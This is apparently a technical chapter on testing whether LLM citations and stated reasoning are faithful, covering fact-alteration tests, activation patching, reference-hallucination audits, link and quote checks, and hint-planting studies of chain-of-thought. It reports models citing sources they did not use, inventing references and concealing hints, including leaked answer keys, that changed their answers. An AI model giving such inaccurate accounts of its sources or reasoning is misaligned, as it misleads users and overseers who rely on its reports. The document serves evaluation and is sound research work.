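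With the phrase planted in a retrieved but uncited passage, the citation moved to that passage in 9.1% to 14.8% of cases on three sets of questions about Wikipedia passages, and in 2.9% on a set with web texts. Without the phrase, the model cited none of these passages for the claim. For passages that the answer already cited elsewhere, planting the phrase did not raise the citation rate. Counting any citation of the passage, the rate was 79% to 90% with the phrase and 100% without it.

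Khan and Bhuyan also tested three search agents that other researchers had trained from the same model, using rewards mainly for correct final answers. None cited more faithfully than the original model, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. The test could have missed changes smaller than about seven points. This is unsurprising, since the rewards did not depend on which passage the model cited.

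Khan and Bhuyan acknowledge another possible reading of the planting test. The doctored passage contains words from the claim, so a model that cites it may just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. Even a citation that moves for a bad reason doesn't show that the answer came from memory, because the model may have read Ledger's name in the article and then picked the marker by matching words.

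### Changing the fact instead of the citation

Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, tested whether a model's answer came from the retrieved passages or from memory. They replaced a value, usually a date, everywhere in the passages and asked the question again. If the model gave the new value, it had used the passages, but if it still gave the old one, they concluded that it had answered from memory. For example, the altered passages gave 1866 for the start of the Seljuk Empire, but Qwen2.5-7B still answered 1037 and cited two of those passages.

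On ASQA, the share of answers from memory ranged from 1.2% for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 13.3% for the 14-billion-parameter one, and was 15.7% for Llama-3.1-8B. In the four models with at least 3 billion parameters, 89% to 100% of the answers from memory had citations. The other answers had citations about as often, so a missing citation doesn't show that the model relied on memory.

The rates depend on how far the new date is from the true one:

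| Change to the date | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 5 years | 4.6% | 8.5% |
| 18 to 40 years | 8.2% | 13.3% |
| 120 to 200 years | 16.3% | 17.6% |

It is sensible for a model to reject an absurd date, so the smallest change probably gives the fairest estimate. In about a quarter of its cases, the 14-billion-parameter model reported the altered date but also gave the true one and said the source seemed wrong. The researchers counted these answers as based on the passages.

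The passage titles were at first left unchanged by mistake, so the model could still read the true value there. Changing them reduced the rate for Qwen2.5-7B from 18.7% to 8.2%.

Abbas and colleagues also report that NLI models couldn't tell whether an answer came from memory or from the passages. They attribute this to post-rationalization, in which a model answers from memory and then cites a source that agrees. That explanation holds for ordinary documents but not for this experiment, where the passages contradicted every answer from memory. The NLI models failed here because they missed changed numbers. For Qwen2.5-7B, the cited passage contained the stated value in none of the 35 answers from memory, compared with 96.5% of the cited answers based on the passages, so even a simple text search would have separated the two groups. When unaltered documents agree with the model's memory,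 however, no check of the text could tell where an answer came from.

### Tracing citations inside a model

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct that decide whether to add a citation. The model consists of layers, each with attention heads, which move information between tokens, and an MLP, which processes each token separately. The researchers ran each question twice. In one run, the document contained the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda", and in the other it was an irrelevant sentence of similar structure. The prompt told the model to cite the document only if it was relevant.

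They then used activation patching, which copies the output of one component from one run into the other. After the answer, they measured how strongly the model preferred an opening bracket, which begins a citation, over a full stop, which ends the sentence. The effect of a patch is

(patched − irrelevant) / (relevant − irrelevant),

where each term is that preference in the run concerned. If it were 4 with the relevant document, −2 with the irrelevant one and 1 after the patch, the score would be 3/6, meaning that the component restored half of the difference.

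The citation depended on several components. An MLP in the first layer processed the name "Uganda" in the document, and the model carried this information to the same name in the question. Attention heads and MLPs in layers 10 to 20 then added to the effect, and later layers raised the probability of the bracket. Disrupting one head in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the preference for citing, but restoring a single head typically brought back only 10% to 30%.

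To confirm that these components mattered, van Dort and Heuss strengthened or weakened their outputs:

- Multiplying the outputs by 1.2 restored more than 90% of citations that the model had wrongly left out, with hardly any effect on the answers.
- Multiplying them by 0.6 removed 9 of 13 citations to irrelevant documents, with a small loss of correct answers.
- On 6,808 harder questions that require several documents, multiplying by 1.2 raised the share of answers citing exactly the right documents from 0.1% to 2.4%.

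The first two results are good evidence that the components influence citing. The third shows that the effect carries over to other questions, though the model still cited the wrong set of documents almost every time.

van Dort and Heuss conclude that citing relies heavily on shallow cues, especially a name that occurs in both the question and the document, and may run separately from answering. They found that the model's internal representation of the answer was not among the strongest influences on the citation. But they didn't trace how the model produces the answer, so they can't say how much the two processes overlap. The design also favors matching names. If the irrelevant documents concern other subjects, the name alone is enough to recognize the relevant one, and a careful reader would use it too. A document about Uganda that doesn't mention its capital would be a harder test of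 whether the model looks any further.

### Testing one citation

For the bridge record, a developer could change the reopening date in D1 to 3 July and ask again. If the answer changes to 4 months, the answer depends on D1. At a temperature above zero, the developer should run both versions several times, since the answer might change even if D1 doesn't.

This doesn't rule out that the model could also have produced the original answer from memory. Qwen2.5-7B could give the right value without documents for 220 of the claims that Abbas and colleagues tested, yet it followed the altered passages for 191 of those. The original documents matched what the model remembered, so either could have been enough. Removing D1 would show whether the model can answer without it, but not whether it relied on D1 or on memory when it had both.

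If the answer stays at 3 months, the cause is less certain. The model may have taken the figure from a user's remark, or it may have read D1 and rejected the new date. Another document may repeat the original date. Changing every copy of the date would rule out this last cause, but the test would then show only that the model used the documents, not that it used the one it cited.

The planting test can show that a particular citation follows copied words, but a citation that doesn't change may still be unfaithful. Activation patching can't yet show whether an individual citation is faithful. Van Dort and Heuss averaged their results over questions with the same sentence structure, and they leave developing a faithfulness test from the findings to future work.

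Testing citations by changing facts in the documents requires at least one more response per citation. Abbas and colleagues tried to avoid this by comparing the probability of the stated value with and without the documents. However, at least 55% of the claims this method flagged were in fact based on the passages, mainly because it detects whether a model could have stated the value without the documents, not whether it used them. For now, developers can estimate how often a system cites sources it didn't use more reliably by changing facts in a sample of its documents than by flagging individual citations.

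## Checking citations with code

Code can answer simple questions about a citation with a lookup or a text search. The table lists six checks, roughly from easiest to hardest. None of them shows whether the model used the source (citation faithfulness). Testing that takes extra runs of the model.

| Check | What a pass establishes | What decides |
|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | the claim has a source attached | code |
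| The identifier is known | the model received a source with that label or address | code |
| The link or DOI resolves | something exists at that address | code, with many unclear cases |
| Title and authors match a registry | the work exists as described | code, with a person for near matches |
| The quote occurs in the source | the source contains those words | code |
| The source supports the claim | a reader could rely on the source for the claim | an LLM judge or a person |

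The link and registry checks don't apply to the bridge record, because the developer supplied both documents. These checks matter when a model searches the web or writes references from memory.

### Finding the citations and checking their labels

In the bridge record, a program only has to test whether the `citations` list is empty. In free text, it must first find the citations and work out which sentences they belong to. Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, describe a deterministic parser that does this for reports in Markdown, a plain-text notation for headings and links:

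1. It evens out spaces and line endings, and removes code blocks, which may contain text that looks like a citation.
2. It turns the rest into a syntax tree, in which each link or footnote is a separate node.
3. It collects the citations from the tree, expands ranges such as "1–3", and merges repeated addresses.
4. It splits the text into sentences and attaches each citation to its own sentence and to any uncited sentences before it in the same passage.

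The last step is useful because people often put one citation at the end of several sentences. But it can also attach a source to a sentence that the source wasn't meant to support. Suppose a report reads "The town has two bridges. The Alder bridge closed on 3 March 1998", with a citation of D1 at the end. The parser assigns D1 to both sentences, although D1 doesn't give the number of bridges. The ALCE benchmark would treat the first sentence as uncited.

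For *Citation Constraints and Reference Hallucinations in Large Language Models*, Davis and Mahmoud (2026) generated 36 academic-style documents with four systems and found more invalid or inconsistent references when the prompt had stricter citation requirements. A validator that requires three references per paragraph therefore needs the later checks as well.

The bridge record's validator already rejects labels that match no supplied document. For a model with web search, a program can check that each cited address is among those the search tool returned. It should first convert the domain names to lower case and remove tracking codes, but leave the rest of each address unchanged, since many servers treat capital and lower-case letters there as different. This check needs no network request, and it catches an invented address even on a website that returns a page for any address.

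### Testing whether a link ever worked

Without such a list, a program can request the page. If that fails, the model may have invented the address, or the page may have existed and gone offline. Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, separate the two cases with the Wayback Machine, a public archive of web pages. Their tool, urlhealth, works roughly like this:

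```
check_link(address):
  status = response to a request for the page's headers
  if the server doesn't allow such requests:
      status = response to a request for the whole page
  if status is 200 (success): return LIVE
  if status is 404 (not found):
      if the archive has a copy from any date: return DEAD
      otherwise: return LIKELY INVENTED
  return UNKNOWN
```

The main survey used a broader version that also counted most other error codes and failed connections as non-resolving. It covered about 23,000 links that ten models wrote in answers to 100 research questions. The table shows five of the ten models.

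| Model | Links | Did not resolve | Did not resolve and had no archived copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with search | 641 | 7.8% | 3.0% |
| OpenAI deep research | 4,121 | 10.1% | 3.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro with search | 1,609 | 5.9% | 4.8% |
| GPT-4o with search | 387 | 8.8% | 8.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro deep research | 11,309 | 18.5% | 13.3% |

Across all ten models, 3% to 13% of the links apparently never existed, but the models are older, so these rates are weak evidence about current ones. Rao and colleagues also conclude that deep research agents, which search in many steps and write long reports, invent more links than models that search once. That conclusion depends on Gemini's agent, which wrote almost three quarters of the agents' links. OpenAI's agent invented fewer than most of the models that search once.

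The archive test can produce both false positives and false negatives. Many academic publishers block automated requests with status 403. In a second experiment with 168,021 links from three newer models, 6.6% to 17.0% of each model's links returned this code, and the researchers didn't count them as failures. They later opened 600 unclear links in a real browser and classed 99.7% of the 403 cases as "not dead". But most of these showed only a paywall or a block page, which doesn't prove that the page exists, because an invented address on the same site might well produce the same block page.

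Gaps in the archive cause the opposite error. If a real page went offline before anyone archived it, the test counts its address as invented. This raises the measured rates by an unknown amount, so it is safer to treat 3% to 13% as an estimate, although Rao and colleagues describe their rates as lower bounds.

A single decision about how to count links can also change the result a lot. In the second experiment, 18.2% of GPT-5.1's links led to Reddit, which limits automated requests. The researchers counted these links as working after checking some by hand, which gave a non-resolving rate of 8.5%. Counting them all as failures would have raised the rate to 26.7%.

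Rao and colleagues then let three models call urlhealth while answering 435 questions, so that they could replace bad links.

| Model | Non-resolving without the tool | Non-resolving with the tool | Still unclear with the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 16.0% | 0.6% | 19.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 6.1% | 0.1% | 10.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4.9% | 0.8% | 20.2% |

The tool clearly helped, but "under 1%" covers only the links it could classify. If 11% of the unclear links were dead, as in the browser test, the total would be about 1% to 3%. The study's breakdown also lists 1.8% of GPT-5.1's links as likely invented, which doesn't fit a total of 0.6%. The breakdown may include links the model proposed and then dropped.

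A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, called the tool but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged, in one case for 14 rounds. The experiment also didn't test whether the new pages supported the claims, so a model can pass this check by replacing a dead link with a live page on another subject.

### Matching a reference to a registry

Academic references often include a DOI, a permanent identifier for a publication. Crossref, a registry of DOIs, stores the title and other details of each work. A DOI that resolves shows that some work has that identifier, but not that it is the work in the reference, so the program must compare titles. Abu Ahmad, Rauscher and colleagues (2026), in *Does Finetuning with Scientific Data Increase Hallucinations?*, use this procedure:

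```
check_reference(reference):
  if the reference has a DOI:
      remove spaces and any web prefix from the DOI
      record = Crossref's entry for the DOI
      accept if record exists and the two titles
          have a similarity of at least 0.9
  candidates = Crossref's top 10 results for the title
  accept if the best candidate has a similarity of at least 0.9
  reject
```

The title search lets the program accept references with a missing or mistyped DOI. It also lets through a real title with another paper's DOI, which a stricter program would report as an error.

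A common way to measure similarity uses the indel distance, d, which is the number of single characters that one must insert or delete to turn one text into the other. For texts of lengths m and n,

similarity = 1 − d / (m + n).

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used the same kind of threshold in an audit of 111 million references. According to their *Supplementary Information for LLM hallucinations in the wild*, two titles match if d / (m + n) is at most 0.1. They also match if inserting, deleting or replacing at most three characters turns one into the other, or if the longer title begins or ends with the shorter one and the shorter one has at least ten letters or digits. The last rule covers references that leave out a subtitle.

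These rules allow for typing errors, but they would also match "Bridge Closures in 1998" with "Bridge Closures in 1996". That is acceptable for an audit meant to avoid false accusations. An editor checking one reference should look at any match that isn't exact.

Abu Ahmad and colleagues don't compare authors, years or journals, because genuine references often differ from Crossref in these details. A preprint may have appeared a year before the journal version. However, a reference with a real title and invented authors passes their check. *Phantom References* (Russinovich, Siva Kumar and Salem, 2026) presents RefChecker, a tool that flags works that don't exist and author lists that differ substantially, but ignores differences in year or journal and small variations in names. RefChecker consults several databases and searches the web for works they don't list. A simple author check could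 compare surnames, ignoring accents and initials, and send the reference to a person if fewer than half match.

Counting only the share of valid references would reward a model for giving one safe reference. Abu Ahmad and colleagues therefore also measure how many valid references it gives. If v of n references are valid, precision P is v/n and recall R is v/5, capped at 1, where 5 is the median number of references per answer. The score is 2PR / (P + R). A single valid reference has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.2, so it scores 0.33. Perplexity's Sonar, which searches the web, averaged 0.45, and GPT-4o-mini, without web search, averaged 0.26. Models trained further on scientific papers scored lower than the general models they came from.

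### Finding a quote in its source

A quote search should ignore differences that don't affect the meaning, such as line breaks, and keep those that do. One way to write it is:

```
clean(text):
  replace curly quotation marks with straight ones
  replace each run of spaces and line breaks with one space

check_quote(quote, source):
  q = clean(quote)
  s = clean(source)
  reject if q has fewer than 20 characters
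  accept if s contains q
  if a passage in s has a similarity of at least 0.9 to q:
      send both to a person
  otherwise reject
```

Quotes need a minimum length because one such as "1998" would occur in both bridge documents. Too much cleaning can also change numbers. Removing all punctuation turns 3.5 into 35, and NFKC, a standard way of simplifying special characters, turns 10² into 102.

The altered quote in the bridge record ends "reopened three months later", while D1 has "reopened on 3 June 1998". The quote has 72 characters and the sentence in D1 has 68. They share 58 characters in the same order, so the indel distance is 72 + 68 − 2 × 58 = 24, and the similarity is 1 − 24/140, or 0.83. The check rejects the quote, but with a threshold of 0.8 the quote would have gone to a person.

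A more dangerous alteration can have a higher similarity score. If the quote had "3 July" instead of "3 June", the distance would be 4 and the similarity 0.97, though the new month changes the answer from three months to four. A program therefore shouldn't accept a quote on a fuzzy match alone, but fuzzy matching works for titles, where small differences are usually harmless.

The genuine quote from D2 fails only when someone compares it with the claim:

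| Check | Altered quote from D1 | Genuine quote from D2 |
|---|---|---|
| A citation is present | passes | passes |
| The label is known | passes | passes |
| The quote occurs in the source | fails | passes |
| The source supports the claim | passes | fails |

A support check doesn't make the quote search unnecessary, because D1 does support the answer of three months, even with an altered quote.

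Developers leave the support check to an LLM judge, a smaller model trained to compare texts, or a person, because a fixed rule can reject correct records. For example, a rule requiring the answer's number to occur in the quote would give the right results for this record, but only because D1's sentence contains a 3 from the date the bridge closed, the third of the month. If the bridge had closed on 5 March and reopened on 5 June, the answer would still be 3, but the rule would reject it. Developers must also supply a complete claim, such as "The Alder bridge was closed for three months", because a judge can't assess "3" alone.

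### How often cited pages support the claims

Onweller and colleagues had 14 models search the web and write reports, then checked every citation their parser found. "Link Works" means software could retrieve the page. An LLM judge provided the other two scores, which measure whether the page was on the same topic as the claim and whether it supported the claim's facts ("Fact Check"). The table shows seven of the models.

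| Model | Link works | Same topic (judge) | Facts supported (judge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

For the 11 commercial models, at least 94% of links worked, but the judge found support for only 39% to 77% of the claims. The three open models produced a report with citations for only 17% to 40% of the questions.

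The gap between working links and supported facts is large enough that it is probably real, but several evaluation choices lower the support scores. The judge gave a claim zero if the page contradicted it or if the judge was uncertain. For the topic score, the judge read at most 5,000 characters of each page, and if the same limit applied to Fact Check, it would have missed any fact further down. The parser's rule for uncited sentences also adds claims that the model may not have meant to attach to the source.

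The judge also checked each claim against one source at a time. A sentence that needs both D1 and D2, such as the earlier comparison of the two closures, would probably fail for both citations, but it gets full marks under ALCE.

Onweller and colleagues calibrated the judge by reviewing 50 to 100 of its decisions by hand.

A second experiment varied the maximum number of tool calls, mostly searches, that two models could make. The table gives the share of claims whose facts the judge found supported.

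| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78.6% | 80.0% |
| 10 | 45.9% | 74.4% |
| 50 | 38.0% | 61.2% |
| 100 | 37.2% | 58.7% |
| 150 | 16.7% | 57.9% |

Support fell by 62 percentage points for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude, while at least 92% of links still worked and were on topic. Onweller and colleagues attribute the drop to information overload, meaning that models mix up facts from different pages as they read more of them. That is plausible, but models that read more pages probably also write more sentences that combine several sources, which this scoring method penalizes. Checking each sentence against all its cited pages together would show how much of the drop remains.

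The samples may also be small. At ten tool calls, 92.3% of Claude's links worked and 74.4% of its claims had support, which matches 36 and 29 out of 39 citations. The study reports 130 questions in its main comparison, but success rates such as 83.3% and 96.7% are impossible with 130 questions and fit 30. The exact percentages deserve little weight, but the decline is unlikely to be chance because it appears in both models.

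### Estimating invented references in 111 million

Zhao and colleagues looked for invented references in about 2.5 million papers from 2020 to 2025. The papers came from three preprint servers (arXiv, bioRxiv and SSRN), which publish papers before peer review, and from a 10% sample of PubMed Central, an archive of biomedical journal articles.

The researchers first searched for each title in two large databases, which matched 95.1% of the references. Many of the rest weren't academic works, or had titles that the software had extracted wrongly. Fixed rules couldn't handle these cases, so the researchers used GPT-4o-mini to remove the non-academic references and extract the titles again, leaving 1.54% unmatched. Finally, they searched Google Scholar. An invented work can appear there just because a paper cites it, so they accepted a work without its own record only if at least three citations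 or other records mentioned it.

Some real works still had no match, for example because of formatting errors or because no database listed them. To avoid counting these as invented, the researchers compared each month's share of unmatched references with the share in November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT. If the share was 0.3% then and 0.7% in a later month, a million references from the later month would include 7,000 without a match. About 3,000 of them would be ordinary errors, and the other 4,000 would count as invented. The method estimates how many references are invented but doesn't identify which ones.

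More exactly, a regression estimates the increase εₜ in the unmatched rate in month t, while holding constant the mix of journals and other venues that the references name. With Rₜ references in that month, the number of invented ones is

Nₜ = Rₜ × εₜ.

By August 2025, the increase was 0.39 percentage points on arXiv, 0.21 on bioRxiv, 1.91 on SSRN and 0.27 in PubMed Central. The data ended that month, so Zhao and colleagues used an exponential curve to project the last four months and estimated 146,932 invented references for 2025. Nearly two thirds of August's total came from PubMed Central, where they examined only a tenth of the papers and apparently scaled up the result.

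The estimate assumes that ordinary errors stayed as common as they were in November 2022. To test this, eight students looked up 100 unmatched references from each of the four collections without using LLM tools. In all four, the share they found invented agreed with the estimate within the margin of error. The audit also misses some cases, because a real title with false authors counts as a match.

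A team led by Maxim Topaz at Columbia University instead looked for individual fabrications in nearly 2.5 million biomedical papers. Retraction Watch's *One in 277 PubMed-indexed papers in 2026 shows fabricated references, says analysis* (2026) reports that one in 277 papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 cited a work that didn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. Topaz told 林 (2026), in *AI催生生物医学科研危机？*, that false alarms were the hardest technical problem. The team verified 97.1 million references, so an error rate of one in 10,000 would have produced about 9,700 false alarms, more than twice the number of fabrications it found. The team therefore had an LLM screen the candidates and independent reviewers check the results, with a final accuracy of 91%.

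The two audits disagree widely. Topaz's team found 56.9 fabricated references per 10,000 papers in early 2026. PubMed Central papers have about 51 references each, so the estimate by Zhao and colleagues implies more than 1,000 per 10,000 papers at an earlier date. Part of the gap is probably because Topaz's team counted only references it could identify as fabricated. The students' manual check supports the higher figure, but the total of 146,932 is best treated as a rough estimate.

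### What preprint servers, publishers and courts do

arXiv holds each author responsible for a paper's whole content, however they produced it. FlowingData (2026) quotes a statement by Thomas Dietterich, who chairs its computer science section, that this includes incorrect references from AI tools. Authors risk a one-year suspension if there is "incontrovertible evidence" that they submitted unchecked AI output, as arXiv's scientific director, Steinn Sigurðsson, told CERN Courier (2026). A reference to a nonexistent paper can be such evidence. arXiv uses a detection algorithm to find suspect papers, and readers can report others. After the suspension, some authors must first submit work that has passed peer review elsewhere.

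This is not a check of every reference. Before arXiv announced these penalties, its moderators rejected papers with invented references disproportionately often, but Zhao and colleagues estimate that 78.8% of such references still got through. Experts quoted in Times Higher Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) welcomed the penalties but doubted that arXiv could enforce them at scale. Sigurðsson said that detection tools quickly become outdated as AI changes and users react to arXiv's measures.

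Peer review doesn't reliably remove invented references either. Zhao and colleagues followed 2,241 bioRxiv preprints into journals and estimated that 85.3% of the invented references remained. Publishers had taken no action on over 98% of the affected papers in Topaz's audit, according to Retraction Watch. Cost is unlikely to be the obstacle to checking, since Russinovich and colleagues scanned a conference's papers for about $0.04 each. They found that roughly one in twenty papers at two leading 2025 conferences, NeurIPS and USENIX Security, had at least two references that were probably invented.

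Such checks become less reliable if invented references enter the databases. Zhao and colleagues found a growing number of works that Google Scholar lists only because other papers cite them. Zhao and colleagues' own check would accept an invented reference once three papers had copied it.

Courts have sanctioned lawyers for filing briefs with invented cases, as in *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), where a New York lawyer's brief cited cases that ChatGPT had made up. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* describes a test of eight generations of free ChatGPT models on about 100 legal drafting tasks. The researchers checked more than 8,000 citations against two legal databases, CourtListener and Westlaw, and found that GPT-5.1 had invented 6.57% of its citations, a higher share than earlier GPT-4o models had. Newer models also cited more cases per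 document and chose less familiar ones, which take longer to verify.

A Stanford study, described by Губайловский in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше*, found that the newest models hardly ever invent references. If so, checking that a source exists matters less, and checking that it supports the claim matters more. In *Agent Skill*, Turner (2026) describes an error that had nothing to do with AI. Turner, who adds every reference by hand, cited a 2009 article by Vicens and Bourne instead of their 2007 article. Both articles exist, so a registry check would accept either one.

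## Testing whether stated reasoning reflects what the model does

Code can check the date subtraction in the bridge record's `reasoning` field, but it can't show whether that subtraction led the model to answer 3. Readers often assume that it did. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain-of-thought (written step-by-step reasoning) also treated it as a way to interpret the model. Among medical papers, 16 of 42 did.

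Researchers test whether stated reasoning reflects what a model does by adding hints or other influences to the prompt, corrupting the written reasoning, or examining the model's internals. They find that models often don't mention influences that changed their answers, but the measured rate depends heavily on the hint, the model and the grader. Written reasoning is more informative when a model can't do the task without it.

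### Where the reasoning appears

| Place | Written before the answer? | What the developer receives |
|---|---|---|
| A reasoning field in a schema | only if the field comes first | the full text |
| The visible answer | depends on the prompt and the model | the full text |
| A separate thinking text | yes | the full text, a summary or nothing, depending on the provider |

Only reasoning written before the answer can influence it, though a later explanation may still be accurate.

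Even a `reasoning` field placed before the answer may come too late to affect it if the model has already chosen its answer in a separate thinking text. The developer may not be able to compare the field with that text. According to Google's *Gemini thinking*, the API returns only the final output by default, but developers can turn on summaries of the thinking. A summary may leave out the user's remark even if the thinking text mentions it.

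### Three conditions and five tests

Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, define faithful reasoning as reasoning through which the relevant information passes on its way from the prompt to the answer. With P for the prompt, C for the reasoning and A for the answer, they set three conditions:

- **Sufficiency:** the reasoning is enough to work out the answer. Formally, the entropy H(A | C) is low, meaning that someone who has read the reasoning is left with little uncertainty about the answer.
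- **Completeness:** for someone who has read the reasoning, the prompt adds almost no information about the answer, or I(P; A | C) ≈ 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the reasoning changes the answer.

The third condition always takes an experiment, because a transcript can't show what the model would have answered after different reasoning.

These conditions don't catch every misleading explanation. Suppose the user guesses four months, and the model writes "March to June is 4 months" and answers 4. The reasoning gives the answer, the prompt adds nothing to it, and changing the 4 in the reasoning to 3 would probably change the answer. All three conditions hold, but the reasoning presents the user's guess as the result of a calculation. To discover that, someone has to change the user's guess and see whether the reasoning changes with it.

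| Test | What the researcher does | What the result can show |
|---|---|---|
| Planted hint | adds a suggestion and looks for it in the reasoning | the reasoning left out something that changed the answer |
| Damaged reasoning | cuts the reasoning short or inserts a mistake | whether the answer depends on the written text |
| Early answer | asks for the answer without reasoning | whether the model can manage without it |
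| Resampling | continues the response many times from each step | which steps changed the likely answer |
| Internal signals | predicts the answer from the model's activations | when the answer became predictable |

### Planting a hint

Turpin and colleagues introduced this test in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2023). They added biasing features to prompts, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert. The features changed the models' answers, but the reasoning didn't mention them. *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, an essay on this research, explains that the design roughly holds the reasoning constant while the answer changes, so the reasoning can't be the only cause of the answer.

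In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues ran a larger version of this test on models that reason before answering, using six types of hint in multiple-choice questions. When a hint changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. When reinforcement learning made a model exploit hints more often, the model mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

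Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, extended the test to 12 open models and 498 questions, from a general knowledge test (MMLU) and a set of graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond). The procedure had four steps:

1. The model answers the question without a hint.
2. It answers again with a hint that points to a randomly chosen wrong option.
3. The hint counts as an influence if the answer changes to that option.
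4. For those cases only, a grader decides whether the reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of influenced answers that pass the last step. With Claude Sonnet 4 as the grader, it was 69.7% overall and ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Model size hardly predicted the rate.

This rate doesn't measure how often a model follows hints, which matters to anyone using the answers. Multiplying the share of answers changed by a hint by the share of those changed answers whose reasoning doesn't acknowledge it gives a rough estimate of how often a model follows a hint without disclosing it.

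| Model | Answer changed to the hinted option | Of these, hint acknowledged | Changed without acknowledgment, share of all hinted questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 36.8% | 56.3% | about 16% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 44.6% | 68.3% | about 14% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 22.4% | 39.7% | about 14% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41.2% | 74.8% | about 10% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B-Think | 34.0% | 81.0% | about 6% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 20.2% | 73.1% | about 5% |

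Seed-1.6-Flash has by far the lowest faithfulness rate, but it follows hints half as often as Qwen3.5-27B, so the two models leave a hint's influence undisclosed in about the same share of their answers.

Young measured a faithfulness rate of 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1, nearly twice the 39% that Chen and colleagues measured. Young used more explicit hints, including one that told the model to use an answer key obtained through unauthorized access. Young also mentions two other possible reasons for the difference: a broader definition of acknowledgment, and updates that may have been made to the model. A faithfulness rate therefore describes how a model behaves with a particular set of hints, and is weak evidence of how it would behave with others.

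The bridge example also differs in that the user's remark was correct. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints in logic puzzles but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Tests with wrong hints may therefore make models look more open than they are in ordinary use, where many user suggestions are right.

### How the grader changes the rate

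Young also graded the same answers a second way. A program first searched the reasoning for phrases such as "the professor believes" and counted any match as faithful. Three LLM judges then voted on the rest. This raised the overall faithfulness rate from 69.7% to 82.6%.

| Hint | Claude Sonnet 4 | Phrase search, then three judges |
|---|---|---|
| The model supposedly chose this answer before | 35.5% | 68.6% |
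| A Stanford professor believes it | 53.9% | 97.3% |
| A metadata tag contains it | 69.9% | 60.4% |
| The automatic grader expects it | 77.7% | 80.6% |
| A leaked answer key gives it | 79.4% | 88.4% |

Young concludes from the first column that models are least open about social pressure, but in the second column they acknowledge the professor's opinion more often than any other hint. The ranking of models also changes, with Qwen3.5-27B moving from seventh place to first and OLMo-3.1-32B-Think from third to ninth.

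The phrase search looks for wording that mentions the hint, while Sonnet was asked to judge whether the reasoning depended on it. Suppose the reasoning reads "The professor believes it's B, but I'll work it out myself", and then arrives at B with a poor argument. The phrase search counts this as an acknowledgment, but Sonnet might not, because the reasoning presents B as the model's own conclusion. *Measuring Faithfulness Depends on How You Measure* (2026), Young's companion study, recommends using at least two graders and reporting the range. For the professor hint, agreement between graders was as low as 0.06 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

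Young didn't have people label any answers, so the study can't show which grader is more accurate. The judges may also have missed some acknowledgments, because the three-judge panel was given at most 4,000 characters of each thinking text. That is perhaps 1,000 tokens, while the median thinking text of OLMo-3-7B-Think had 3,818. Sonnet received the same prompt, and if its copies had the same limit, both graders would have missed any hint mentioned only near the end.

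Some answers may also have changed for reasons unrelated to the hint's content. Young ran each version once, and almost any change to a prompt can change the answer to a difficult question. If the new answer happens to match the hint and the reasoning doesn't mention the hint, the test counts the reasoning as unfaithful, even though the hint's content didn't influence the answer.

### What the thinking mentions and the answer leaves out

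In *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026), Young searched the thinking text and the visible answer separately for keywords related to each hint. The study covers 10,506 cases in which a model chose the hinted wrong option.

| Where the keywords appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Thinking text and answer | 32.4% |
| Thinking text only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

GPT-OSS-120B used the keywords in 93.0% of its thinking texts and in none of its 819 answers. Qwen3.5-27B had the lowest share of cases with keywords only in the thinking text, at 19.6%.

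Young's *Lie to Me* describes this gap as systematic suppression, but much of it may come from the answers being short. The prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a reply of a letter and a sentence leaves out nearly everything in the thinking text, not only the hint. Comparing how often answers mention the hint and other important points from the thinking text would show whether models leave out hints in particular. Differences between hints are better evidence that they do. The professor's opinion appeared only in the thinking text in 38.7% of cases, compared with 62.7% for the leaked answer key, so length can't be the whole explanation.

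The keywords also include ordinary words such as "consistent", "source", "pattern" and "evaluation". If a long thinking text about chemistry included "this is consistent with a weak acid", it would count as acknowledging the hint about the model's earlier answer. The true share of thinking texts that acknowledge a hint is therefore uncertain and may be lower than the table suggests.

The result still gives developers a reason to keep the thinking text where the provider supplies it. A reasoning field of one or two sentences resembles the visible answers in this study, so checking only that field will miss many influences mentioned in the thinking text.

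### Damaging or skipping the reasoning

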